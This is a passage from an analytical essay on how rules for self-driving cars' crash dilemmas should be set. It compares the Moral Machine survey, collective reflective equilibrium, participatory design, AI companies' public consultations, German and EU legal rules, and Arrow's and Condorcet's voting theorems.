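Another approach is to ignore the public and apply moral theory. The philosopher John Harris favours this and calls the Moral Machine work "useless". But theorists disagree even about the trolley case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the most well-being, say we must divert it. Some deontologists, who think certain acts are wrong even when they produce the best result, say we must not. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, giving each of the six people a 50% chance of surviving. Moral theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, so excluding the public's intuitions means relying on those of a few philosophers,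 which Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few".

Their alternative adapts *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's method for reasoning about ethics. A person revises both their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgments instead of one person's. It also leaves the ethical theories unrevised, because its purpose is to find a defensible policy, not to settle which theory is true.

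Researchers first screen the answers, checking that they do not change with the order or wording of the questions, that respondents understood the case and had time to think, and that the sample resembles the population. If smaller studies show that people act differently from how they answer, researchers can correct the large survey. Savulescu and colleagues judge that the Moral Machine data largely pass, partly because there are so many responses. This seems too generous, since even a very large sample of volunteers may not resemble the population. They also report no difference between users who relied on pictures and those who relied on text, but the effects were larger among users who opened the written descriptions.

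Next, deliberators compare the surviving preferences with the ethical theories that philosophers take seriously and with relevant professional guidelines. If a preference is widespread and fits most of the theories, there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. Deliberators discard any preference that all or most of the theories oppose, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others oppose. A policy based on it may be legitimate but have only a qualified moral justification, and deliberators might give more weight to the theories that better capture public views.

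The deliberation takes place in two stages. Members of the public first discuss the question, in citizens' juries where possible. Policymakers with ethical and technical expertise then deliberate, drawing on both the survey and the juries' conclusions.

Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to four preferences, using three theories. These are utilitarianism, a Kantian view on which equal dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others, and Rawls's contractualism. Contractualists ask what rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which person in the accident they would be. One of the four preferences, about disability, comes from a separate study because the Moral Machine did not include it.

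| Preference for sparing | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | For | For | Against | Keep |
| Younger people | For | For, if the age gap is large | Against | Deliberate further; perhaps count only large gaps |
| Women | Against | Against | Against | Drop |
| People without disabilities | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Against | Gather evidence first |

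The Kantian objection to counting lives gives way because it conflicts with the other two theories and with nearly everyone's intuitions. In one study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two chose to toss a coin. They also cite a finding that people's choices behind a veil of ignorance closely resemble utilitarian ones. This similarity is awkward for a method that looks for agreement among theories, because two theories that nearly always agree should perhaps not count as independent support.

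Governments have begun to take an interest in collective reflective equilibrium. CREST-SG, a national research programme in Singapore, uses the method and covers AI, pandemics and medicine, according to a job notice (Bauer 2026). Savulescu is one of the programme's leaders.

### What happens to the preference for higher status

Savulescu and colleagues list the preference for sparing people of higher status but do not apply their rules to it. We can still infer roughly how it would fare under those rules, but the case is harder than it looks.

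At the screening stage, the finding would pass the tests for order and layout but do worse on others, because the survey didn't let people choose equal treatment or encourage them to reflect. A better survey would offer that choice, allow people time and ask for their reasons. If the preference then disappeared, it would be screened out. It would also be screened out if it turned out to come from contempt for homeless people, because an intuition no longer helps justify a rule once we trace it to prejudice.

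Suppose the preference for saving executives over homeless people persists, and respondents give different reasons for it. Some say executives deserve more. Others say an executive probably has more people depending on them, or that a homeless person is likely to die sooner anyway.

None of the three theories supports the claim about what people deserve. Kantians reject the idea that some people have greater worth, utilitarians count well-being and not merit, and someone behind the veil of ignorance who might turn out to be homeless would hardly agree to be hit first. The other reasons are harder to dismiss. Utilitarians care about dependants and remaining years of life, and the argument that led contractualists to favour the young might apply to any large difference in life expectancy. So the theories do not rule out status as a criterion quite as clearly as they rule out sex.

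But these reasons are about dependants and life expectancy, not status. A homeless woman may have three children while an executive has none. The appropriate correction is to remove status and consider those two factors directly, with the same caution as for age.

The deliberators might well reject those too. A car cannot detect who has children. If homeless people die younger partly because society has treated them badly, a rule that counts their shorter lives against them adds to the mistreatment, and a citizens' jury that included people who had been homeless would probably point this out. The public could then discuss the two questions that the preference for executives had concealed, but the preference itself would be gone and no rule about status would remain.

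### Discussion instead of a tally

All of this depends on knowing people's reasons, which the Moral Machine did not record. An article in The Conversation objects to tallies on this ground, arguing that clicking on an online quiz shows what people think before they have exercised their judgment. How to handle moral disagreement is itself a moral question, and the democratic answer is for citizens to take part in the decision and justify their positions to one another. A driver who had killed someone could not defend the choice by saying that most people would have done the same, and it is not obvious why a car's manufacturer could.

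Discussion can improve a decision in ways that counting preferences cannot. Someone who hears that executives have more dependants can ask whether that is true, and someone who is hard on jaywalkers can learn that the pedestrian might be a child. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu make a similar point about referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, using the example of whether people responsible for their own ill health should have lower priority for treatment. A referendum often gives a coarse result that leaves out the reasoning behind the votes, even though it appears to guarantee legitimacy. For instance, a majority vote to give smokers lower priority would not show whether voters meant to include people who became addicted at 14.

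Such a discussion is usually organised as a *citizens' assembly*. Organisers select ordinary people who together resemble the population, give them evidence and time, and ask for recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore argues for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

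An assembly still has to aggregate its members' preferences. Members may disagree even after a month of discussion, and the car needs one rule, so they will have to vote. Discussion changes the quality of the preferences that go into the vote. But members who have spent weeks listening to evidence may end up with views quite unlike those of the public they represent, and everyone else then has to trust a process they took no part in.

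### The 412 Food Rescue system

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to combine reflection with voting in a working organisation. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers, who each handled over 100 donations on a busy day, often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly, but sending it to poorer areas could mean longer drives. Lee and colleagues asked the people involved to decide how much each consideration should count.

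The 23 participants represented the nonprofit's staff, food donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, and a computer estimated the weight they gave each factor, using the same statistical model that Noothigattu's group used for cars. Participants could then write their own scoring rules, test them on examples and answer more questions if they had changed their minds. One volunteer realised that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter.

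The 15 people who completed the process each compared the two versions of their views and chose one to vote for them. Ten chose the model that the computer had learned from their answers, and five chose the rules they had written. One of those five, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case reactions. His choice shows that a model can predict a person's answers without being the one that person would endorse.

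For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The study had only three staff members, so each one's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's and eight times as much as a donor's. The system shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and explains how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision.

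Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality among recipients with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone receives the same amount and 100 when one recipient gets everything. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5%. Food also went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

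These are good results, but they do not show that participation produced them. The dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, whereas the algorithm considered every eligible one. An algorithm the staff designed alone might have done equally well, but the test did not include one. The evidence for participation itself comes from interviews, in which all the participants said that including several groups made them see the algorithm and the organisation as fairer. However, one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, and she wondered whether other participants had put enough thought into their models.

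The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but they did not take part. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought they would know too little about the delivery process, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues plan to include the recipients themselves in later work. All but one of the participants were white.

Rare dilemmas are also much less suited to rules set by participants. Dispatchers make thousands of decisions, so participants, who know the organisations and the roads, can see what their rules do and revise them. Brake failures are too rare for anyone to watch a rule at work for five months and then adjust it.

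### What AI companies have asked the public

Developers of language models have run larger public consultations, though on how a chatbot should behave rather than whom a car should hit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from what it calls a growing consensus that developers should not decide this alone. About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The AI company Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", written principles for training a model. Researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a standard one. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

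According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* summary, the values in the two constitutions overlapped by roughly 50%. Claude, the model customers were using, had been trained on the version the company wrote.

OpenAI first funded outside teams to design democratic processes, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The company then ran its own study, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants did not read the document, so the company had an AI model rank the same replies by following it. Their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the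 time, although the model's earlier training on human preferences may have raised the figure. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt two changes that participants favoured, which would have allowed political material tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. OpenAI reasonably explains that it holds back in such cases because participants judged one conversation at a time, and a reply that seems harmless in one conversation could support manipulation if the model gave it to millions of people. It also acknowledges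 that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI researchers in January 2026, looks more closely at people's reasons. Participants wrote or rated about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts. One version of the dataset keeps all the criteria, including those that conflict. The other keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

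One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full list, participants on balance wanted the model to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short list omits both. Under it, the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertisements. In a follow-up test, the short lists matched the group's ranking of replies on 76% of pairs and the full lists on 75%. Dropping the disagreements did not reduce the match with the group's average, but that measure would not show what dissenters lost.

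In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment. Anthropic relied more on expertise for its current constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank colleagues and external reviewers and list several Claude models among the contributors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy.

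### Who decides what to discard

Every version of this view gives someone the power to set public preferences aside. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell how much real agency a participatory project gives people. One rough test is whether a different answer from the public would have changed the outcome. Under collective reflective equilibrium, a stronger preference for sparing women would have changed nothing, because all three theories oppose it. A preference for sparing the old might have changed the policy on age, where the theories disagree. The public therefore has real influence, but only on questions that the approved theories do not settle.

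The conclusions then depend heavily on who approves the theories. Savulescu and colleagues consider using the principles that the population itself holds, which would favour legitimacy, but they lean towards those that moral philosophers take seriously. A panel that added Confucian or Catholic ethics to the list could reach different conclusions from the same survey. Lee and colleagues face the same problem when they suggest excluding participants with socially unacceptable opinions, and they acknowledge that someone would have to find an ethical way to decide which opinions those are.

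Defenders can reply that a pure tally is filtered too. The Moral Machine's designers left out race and nationality, a choice The Conversation article supports. Nobody voted on that omission, and it restricted what the public could express more than any later review could have. Filtering after the survey at least leaves a record of what people wanted and why officials refused it.

They can also point out that consultation need not be the only democratic check on the rule. Savulescu and colleagues expect the policy to go through ordinary democratic politics, so voters who think the deliberators discarded the wrong preferences can elect a government that will change it. This is a good answer for a transport ministry, but it does not work for a company, because users can leave but cannot vote out its managers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes this objection to Anthropic's constitution,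 which places the company above operators and users. The paper adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when they should remain open to public debate.

Companies also choose the questions. OpenAI's participants ranked replies to prompts the company had selected, so they could influence how a chatbot discusses politics but not how quickly the company builds the next one. Yet *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI is moving too fast, and *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

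A company could give participants more authority by announcing in advance which rules a survey might change and what would justify overriding the answers. OpenAI published proposals it had rejected, which lets outsiders dispute its reasons, but it gave those reasons after seeing what people wanted.

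## The case for fixed rights and legal duties

A constitution lists in advance some things that no later majority may do to anyone, and supporters of fixed rights want similar limits for machines. They argue that a homeless pedestrian's safety should not depend on whether a panel decides to discard the public's preference for sparing executives. In their view, the pedestrian had a claim to equal protection before any survey and would keep it even if every respondent chose to save the executive.

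This view leaves plenty for the public to decide but rules out certain reasons, however many people hold them. Its supporters argue that people have equal standing, that what people prefer can differ from what is right, and that drivers, manufacturers and governments already owe duties to everyone on the road.

### Equal standing

If people have equal worth, their protection must not depend on age, sex or status. German lawyers connect this idea with human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution protects. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, cites the principle that it violates human dignity to degrade anyone to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Allowing an algorithm to decide who dies could therefore look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth less.

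Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that equality should override our reaction to a single crash because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves away from a child does so once, but software does it in every car that runs it, so designers should ask what kind of world their rule would create. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park under a rule that favours the young. Children can run about safely because the cars swerve around them and hit elderly people instead. The elderly can therefore no longer go shopping like everyone else.

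The car park is an exaggeration, because a car moving at parking speed can usually stop. But the burden of such a rule adds up over many emergencies. Suppose that 100 emergencies a year each endanger one older and one younger person. If cars chose by coin toss, about 50 of each would die. Moral Machine respondents spared the younger side about three times in four, but a car that always followed the majority would kill the older person all 100 times.

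Jaques asks the same question about rules based on conduct. If cars drove onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, the road would become the safer place to walk. If cars hit jaywalkers rather than other people, jaywalking would in effect carry the death penalty. The comparison with punishment is not quite right, since a rule might direct an unavoidable danger towards whoever helped create it without implying that they deserve to die. Being hit would still be a harsh consequence of jaywalking, which, as Jaques points out, pedestrians in Manhattan can hardly avoid.

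Jaques also holds the survey partly responsible for the preference for executives. A user who sees only a businessperson and a homeless person has little else to base a choice on, so the question implies that occupation matters. Yet the label reveals almost nothing about how much good either person does, and a car could not tell their status from their clothes. The survey team seems to agree with Jaques that such experiments are limited as a guide to policy. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, Bonnefon has explained that the team included status to highlight those limits.

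Age is the hardest case for the equal-standing argument. Most people keep the same sex for life, but everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favoured the young would protect people early in life and expose them later, so it might treat whole lives equally. It would not do so for people who are already old when it begins, because they would be exposed without ever having been protected.

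### From a preference to an "ought"

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the researchers and thinks it fails at every step. First, they find out what the public would prefer to happen. Second, they claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions to any dilemma. Third, they presume that the public's agreement amounts to a moral licence. Fourth, they treat this licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle when their deaths would save those inside.

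The move from agreement to a moral licence matters most here, because it needs a premise that no survey can supply:

1. Most respondents prefer that the car spare the younger person.
2. A car should do what most respondents prefer.
3. So the car should spare the younger person.

The Moral Machine supports only the first line, and polling the public on the second would not support it either. The second line would also direct the car at the homeless pedestrian. A supporter of voting can avoid this by counting only preferences that respect people's equality, but that concedes the critics' point that a right should limit the vote.

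The second line may still be defensible, for example by Noothigattu and colleagues' argument that society has no better way to approximate the right answer. Harris's reconstruction is also a little unfair to Awad and colleagues, who do not think public preferences should necessarily be the main basis for the rules.

Harris also cites the English case of R v Dudley and Stephens (1884), in which starving sailors adrift in a boat killed and ate the cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder even though they had acted to save several lives, and a vote in the boat would not have changed the verdict. Harris notes that the Court of Appeal did accept necessity as a defence in 2000, in a case about separating conjoined twins, but the judges limited their ruling to that case.

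The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to the quality of the votes. According to Rigley's summary of his argument in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), the Moral Machine's users reacted to pictures without having to reason about them, and in Etienne's words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Like the article in The Conversation, he prefers argument to counting votes. Etienne also gave a talk titled *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, and its abstract calls theories of computational social choice, which deal with computing group decisions from individual preferences, a great danger for democracies.

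Much of this is an objection to uninformed voting, which a citizens' assembly could address. Etienne's argument about responsibility applies to informed voting too. He argues that a machine is not a moral agent, so nobody is properly answerable for a death if the machine makes the ethical decision. He would leave such decisions to human drivers. But a driverless taxi has no driver, and its manufacturer and operator can still answer for the rule they installed.

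A related complaint is that dilemmas should not be used to score machines, as when researchers compare language models' answers with the Moral Machine's averages. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) treats this as a misuse of philosophical thought experiments, with the self-driving car as its main example. Philosophers invented trolley cases to find out why two similar choices seem so different, and a case that is useful because people disagree about it is a poor standard for scoring answers.

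### Duties that come before the emergency

Drivers and manufacturers already owe a duty of care to everyone on the road. They owe working brakes to a criminal as much as to a baby, although Moral Machine respondents were far more willing to spare the baby. A survey could not cancel that duty to unpopular people, and it is hard to see why it should lapse in a dilemma, when they need it most.

In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) argues that governments also have a duty under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and requires states to take reasonable precautions against lethal dangers they know or should know about. States need not ban traffic, but they must regulate it, for instance by limiting drivers' blood alcohol. Kirchmair concludes that the law must settle how cars respond to dilemmas, because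 companies have no authority to decide this. He objects to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety first in a crash.

Most of these duties apply before anything goes wrong. Jaques recommends guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines, which the Moral Machine's pictures leave out. But a duty to prevent dilemmas doesn't determine what a car should do when one still occurs. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default and not take evasive action. That rule is sensible for most emergencies but offers little help when the brakes have failed.

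Criminal law does not settle the question either. Kirchmair describes a case that the German jurist Hans Welzel invented in 1951, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel asked whether the official was culpable. A court can excuse one person who acted under terrible pressure without approving the act as a general rule, but an engineer who writes the rule years earlier in an office does not have that excuse.

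### Germany's ethical rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in turning these arguments into rules. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 experts, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, two of which directly address whom a car may harm.

Rule 7 gives human life priority once every precaution has failed. Cars must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The members knew that following the rule could have bad results, such as an oil spill if a car hit a road tanker. They kept it because it was technically feasible and seemed likely to reduce harm in most cases.

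Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means treating one person's death as justified because it saves others. But under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule also bars people involved in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved.

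The commission reconciles the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries by distinguishing a choice between known victims from a rule made before anyone knows who the victims will be. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court ruled on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce them to instruments. The passengers on such a plane would be identifiable, but when engineers write a car's software, nobody knows who will be in front of the car years later. If the software lowers everyone's risk equally, even the person it eventually kills had reason to want it beforehand. The commission compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

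Suppose a country has ten million people, and six times a year a car heading for five of them could swerve and kill one person instead. If cars never swerve, 30 people die each year and the average annual risk is three in a million. If cars always swerve, six people die and the risk is 0.6 in a million. Swerving lowers everyone's risk if everyone is equally likely to be in any of the positions. But someone who always walks alone is never among the five, so swerving only adds to that person's risk. The commission's reasoning requires the risk to fall for every road user "in equal measure", and a rule based on numbers may not meet that condition.

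The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, but its members could not fully agree and asked for further research.

### What became law

The German parliament adopted a narrower version in its Autonomous Driving Act, which amended the Road Traffic Act and took effect in July 2021. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended to 12 May 2026, requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system must not weigh those lives further "on the basis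 of personal characteristics" (translated from German).

The November 2023 edition from the Bundesministerium der Justiz contains the same provisions word for word. A vehicle can now qualify through European Union type approval under Regulation 2022/1426, a binding regulation the EU enacted in August 2022 (Kirchmair). EU approval does not avoid the ban, because the German act still requires vehicles to meet its own technical conditions.

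The table compares both sets of German rules with the preferences that Awad and colleagues found.

| Choice | Moral Machine respondents | Ethics Commission | Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly favoured people | People come first | Human life has top priority |
| More or fewer people | Strongly favoured more | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No express rule |
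| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | No distinction | No weighting |
| Women or men, fit or large people | Favoured women and the fit | No distinction | No weighting |
| Executives or homeless people | Favoured executives | No distinction, if status is a personal feature | No weighting, if status is a personal characteristic |
| Lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers | Favoured the lawful | No express rule | No express rule |
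| Pedestrians or passengers | Slightly favoured pedestrians | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No express rule |

German law and the public clearly agree only about animals, and for different reasons. Rule 7 would stand even if respondents had preferred to save animals over people. The law and the public disagree most sharply about age, which was the third-strongest preference in the survey but is a distinction that both German texts exclude.

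The commission's rules and respondents' preferences about pedestrians match less closely than they appear to. The commission does not define "non-involved", and someone walking across a road may count as part of the traffic, unlike someone sitting outside a café. The commission also declines to require a car's users to give up their lives for others. Respondents only slightly favoured sparing pedestrians, regardless of who had created the danger.

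Parliament left out both the ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce the number of injuries. Kirchmair therefore thinks the act falls short of being a model for other countries. He suggests that the state's duty to protect life may even require it to let cars sacrifice fewer people to save more. This would bring the law closer to public opinion, with a human right as the justification.

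### European guidance

Bonnefon, who helped create the Moral Machine, later chaired an expert group for the European Commission. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 non-binding recommendations. The group warns that letting a car actively choose to hit a particular person may be ethically and legally impermissible. It also doubts that anyone can pinpoint when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma, so it treats dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management.

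Their test covers the whole sequence of events before a crash. By default, the car's action in a dilemma is acceptable if the car has followed their ethical and legal principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They want the public to deliberate about this approach, but their recommendation does not make the car's behaviour depend on a ranking of victims.

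They do allow cars to treat some road users differently. Regulators would compare a group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If, hypothetically, cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours and 15% of the deaths, their share of the deaths would be three times their share of the time. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists or leave them more room, as long as total harm to other groups did not exceed its current level.

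Bonnefon and colleagues suggest similar caution around young children, because their movements are hard to predict. Children would therefore get extra protection, as the public wants, but so would wheelchair users and people with impaired sight. The German ban allows a car to slow down for a child, because it applies only once a danger to life is unavoidable. At that point, the car may not choose to hit a pensioner instead of a child on the basis of age.

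### What fixed rules leave open

In the failed-brakes case, the car can kill either three elderly pedestrians or the man, woman and boy inside it. The German act doesn't settle the choice, because the numbers are equal and the act excludes age and sex as grounds for choosing. The commission's rule about uninvolved people might protect the pedestrians, but they are crossing against the signal, and a lawyer for the passengers could argue that the pedestrians helped create the danger.

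Several rules would treat everyone as equals. The car could always stay on course, always protect people outside it, or choose at random. Jaques considers random choice for cases that remain after planners have done all they can to prevent them. Each rule would harm different people, and a commitment to equal treatment is not enough to choose among them. The public could vote on which rule to use without making anyone's protection depend on their age, sex or status.

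A ban on weighting also does not guarantee equal protection. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small objects less easily, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Because current systems cannot reliably identify age, sex or social status, a manufacturer can obey the ban without effort while its cars endanger some people more than others. The European recommendation to compare harm with exposure is better suited to finding such differences.

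A critic can also object that the Ethics Commission was a small group with opinions of its own. Its 14 members included a member of Daimler's management board, Volkswagen's head of research and development, and the president of Germany's largest motoring association, as well as a Catholic bishop and the head of a consumer federation. The commission admits that the constitutional court's position on sacrificing innocent people is controversial among lawyers and ethicists. The gap between "is" and "ought" is a problem for the commission too, since a court's prohibition is also a fact, and someone still has to explain why the court was right.

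Defenders can answer that the commission published its reasons and that an elected parliament then wrote the ban on using personal characteristics into law. This is a good answer, but it bases the rule's authority on a majority vote, and defenders hold that a majority may enact and enforce a right that it should not abolish. They therefore need an argument for the right itself. Equal standing is one such argument, but it supports excluding sex and status more strongly than excluding age.

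The backlash that Awad and colleagues warn of could delay safer cars and lead to more deaths. Someone who believes in fixed rights can accept that risk or try to persuade the public. Persuasion may be easier than the Moral Machine's results suggest, because many people choose equal treatment when a survey offers that option.

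## What the voting theorems rule out and what they leave open

Each position described so far leaves some decision to a group, whether the general public, a citizens' assembly or an ethics commission. Even if every member ranks the options clearly, the group may have no overall ranking for the car to follow.

Ana, Ben and Carla, the voters from the earlier example, now rank three groups of pedestrians by whom the car should spare first. Group X is three elderly people crossing where there is no signal, Y is two children crossing on red, and Z is one adult crossing on green. This time each voter bases the ranking on a single consideration.

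| Voter | What counts | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Number of lives | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Youth | Y | Z | X |
| Carla | Lawful crossing | Z | X | Y |

Of the three voters, Ana and Carla prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Carla prefer Z to X. So each option loses a majority vote to one of the others. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the same 1785 work as his jury theorem.

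Each voter's ranking is consistent, but if the car can save only one group, two of the three voters will prefer some other group to the one it saves. An official who chose the order of the votes could also choose the result. Z wins if the voters compare X with Y and then compare the winner with Z. X wins if they start with Y and Z, and Y wins if they start with Z and X.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps voting on pairs is just a bad method. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method would do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, earlier writers had taken particular methods and studied their properties. Arrow started with properties that people might want and asked which methods have them all. There are five:

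- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for any rankings the voters may have, including those in the table.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of X, Y and Z, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if Ana, Ben and Carla all prefer X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no voter gets their way on every pair regardless of what the others want.
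- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y. It makes no difference where they put Z.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least two voters and three options.

A group of voters is *decisive* if the collective ranking must agree with them whenever they agree with one another. By weak Pareto, all the voters together are decisive. The proof that the conditions conflict shows that smaller and smaller groups must be decisive too, until only one voter is left.

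The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose some group gets X above Y even though everyone else prefers Y. Now let the group rank the options X-Y-Z, while everyone else puts Y above both X and Z. The collective ranking still has X above Y, by independence, and it has Y above Z because every voter does. It must therefore have X above Z. The other voters may order X and Z either way, so the group gets its way on that pair whatever they prefer. Repeating the argument for other pairs makes the group decisive on all of them.

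Next, suppose Ana and Ben together are decisive, and the three voters have the rankings in the table. Ana and Ben both rank Y above Z, so Y is above Z in the collective ranking. If X is also above Z in the collective ranking, Ana has prevailed on that pair against both other voters, and by the previous step she is a dictator. If X is not above Z, then Y must be above X. Only Ben ranks Y above X, so he is a dictator. We can split any larger decisive group in the same way.

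The proof uses the same rankings as the cycle because the two results are related. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, because any method that meets the other conditions must turn some set of rankings into a cycle.

The political scientist William Riker and his followers concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. This isn't a reason to prefer experts when setting rules for the car, because experts face the same problem. The members of Germany's Ethics Commission could have disagreed just as Ana, Ben and Carla do. Savulescu and colleagues ask which preferences most ethical theories support, but three theories can also produce a cycle. A fixed rule such as "always stay on course" avoids cycles because following it involves no aggregation, though a group choosing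 among several such rules could still produce one.

### One dilemma and many

With only two options, a cycle is impossible. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only procedure that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. If voters count equally, only the totals matter. If the options also count equally, equal totals must mean a tie. And if any extra support breaks the tie, the side with more votes wins. In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List names May's theorem and Condorcet's jury theorem as the two best-known theorems supporting majority rule.

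Every Moral Machine scenario had two outcomes, so a majority vote could settle any one of them. But a car's software has to cover all of them, and the majority's choices may be inconsistent. Suppose most people would spare the elderly people over the children, the children over the adult, and the adult over the elderly people. If cars followed the majority each time, the manufacturer would have to tell each victim's family that the people spared had a stronger claim, even though no single ranking of the three groups supports all three decisions.

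A defender of separate votes could reply that each decision had majority support, and that this matters more than consistency between decisions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a family of methods that settle each of a system's decisions by its own vote. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, mention the view that cycles may even protect minorities. In the example, no group of pedestrians loses every time.

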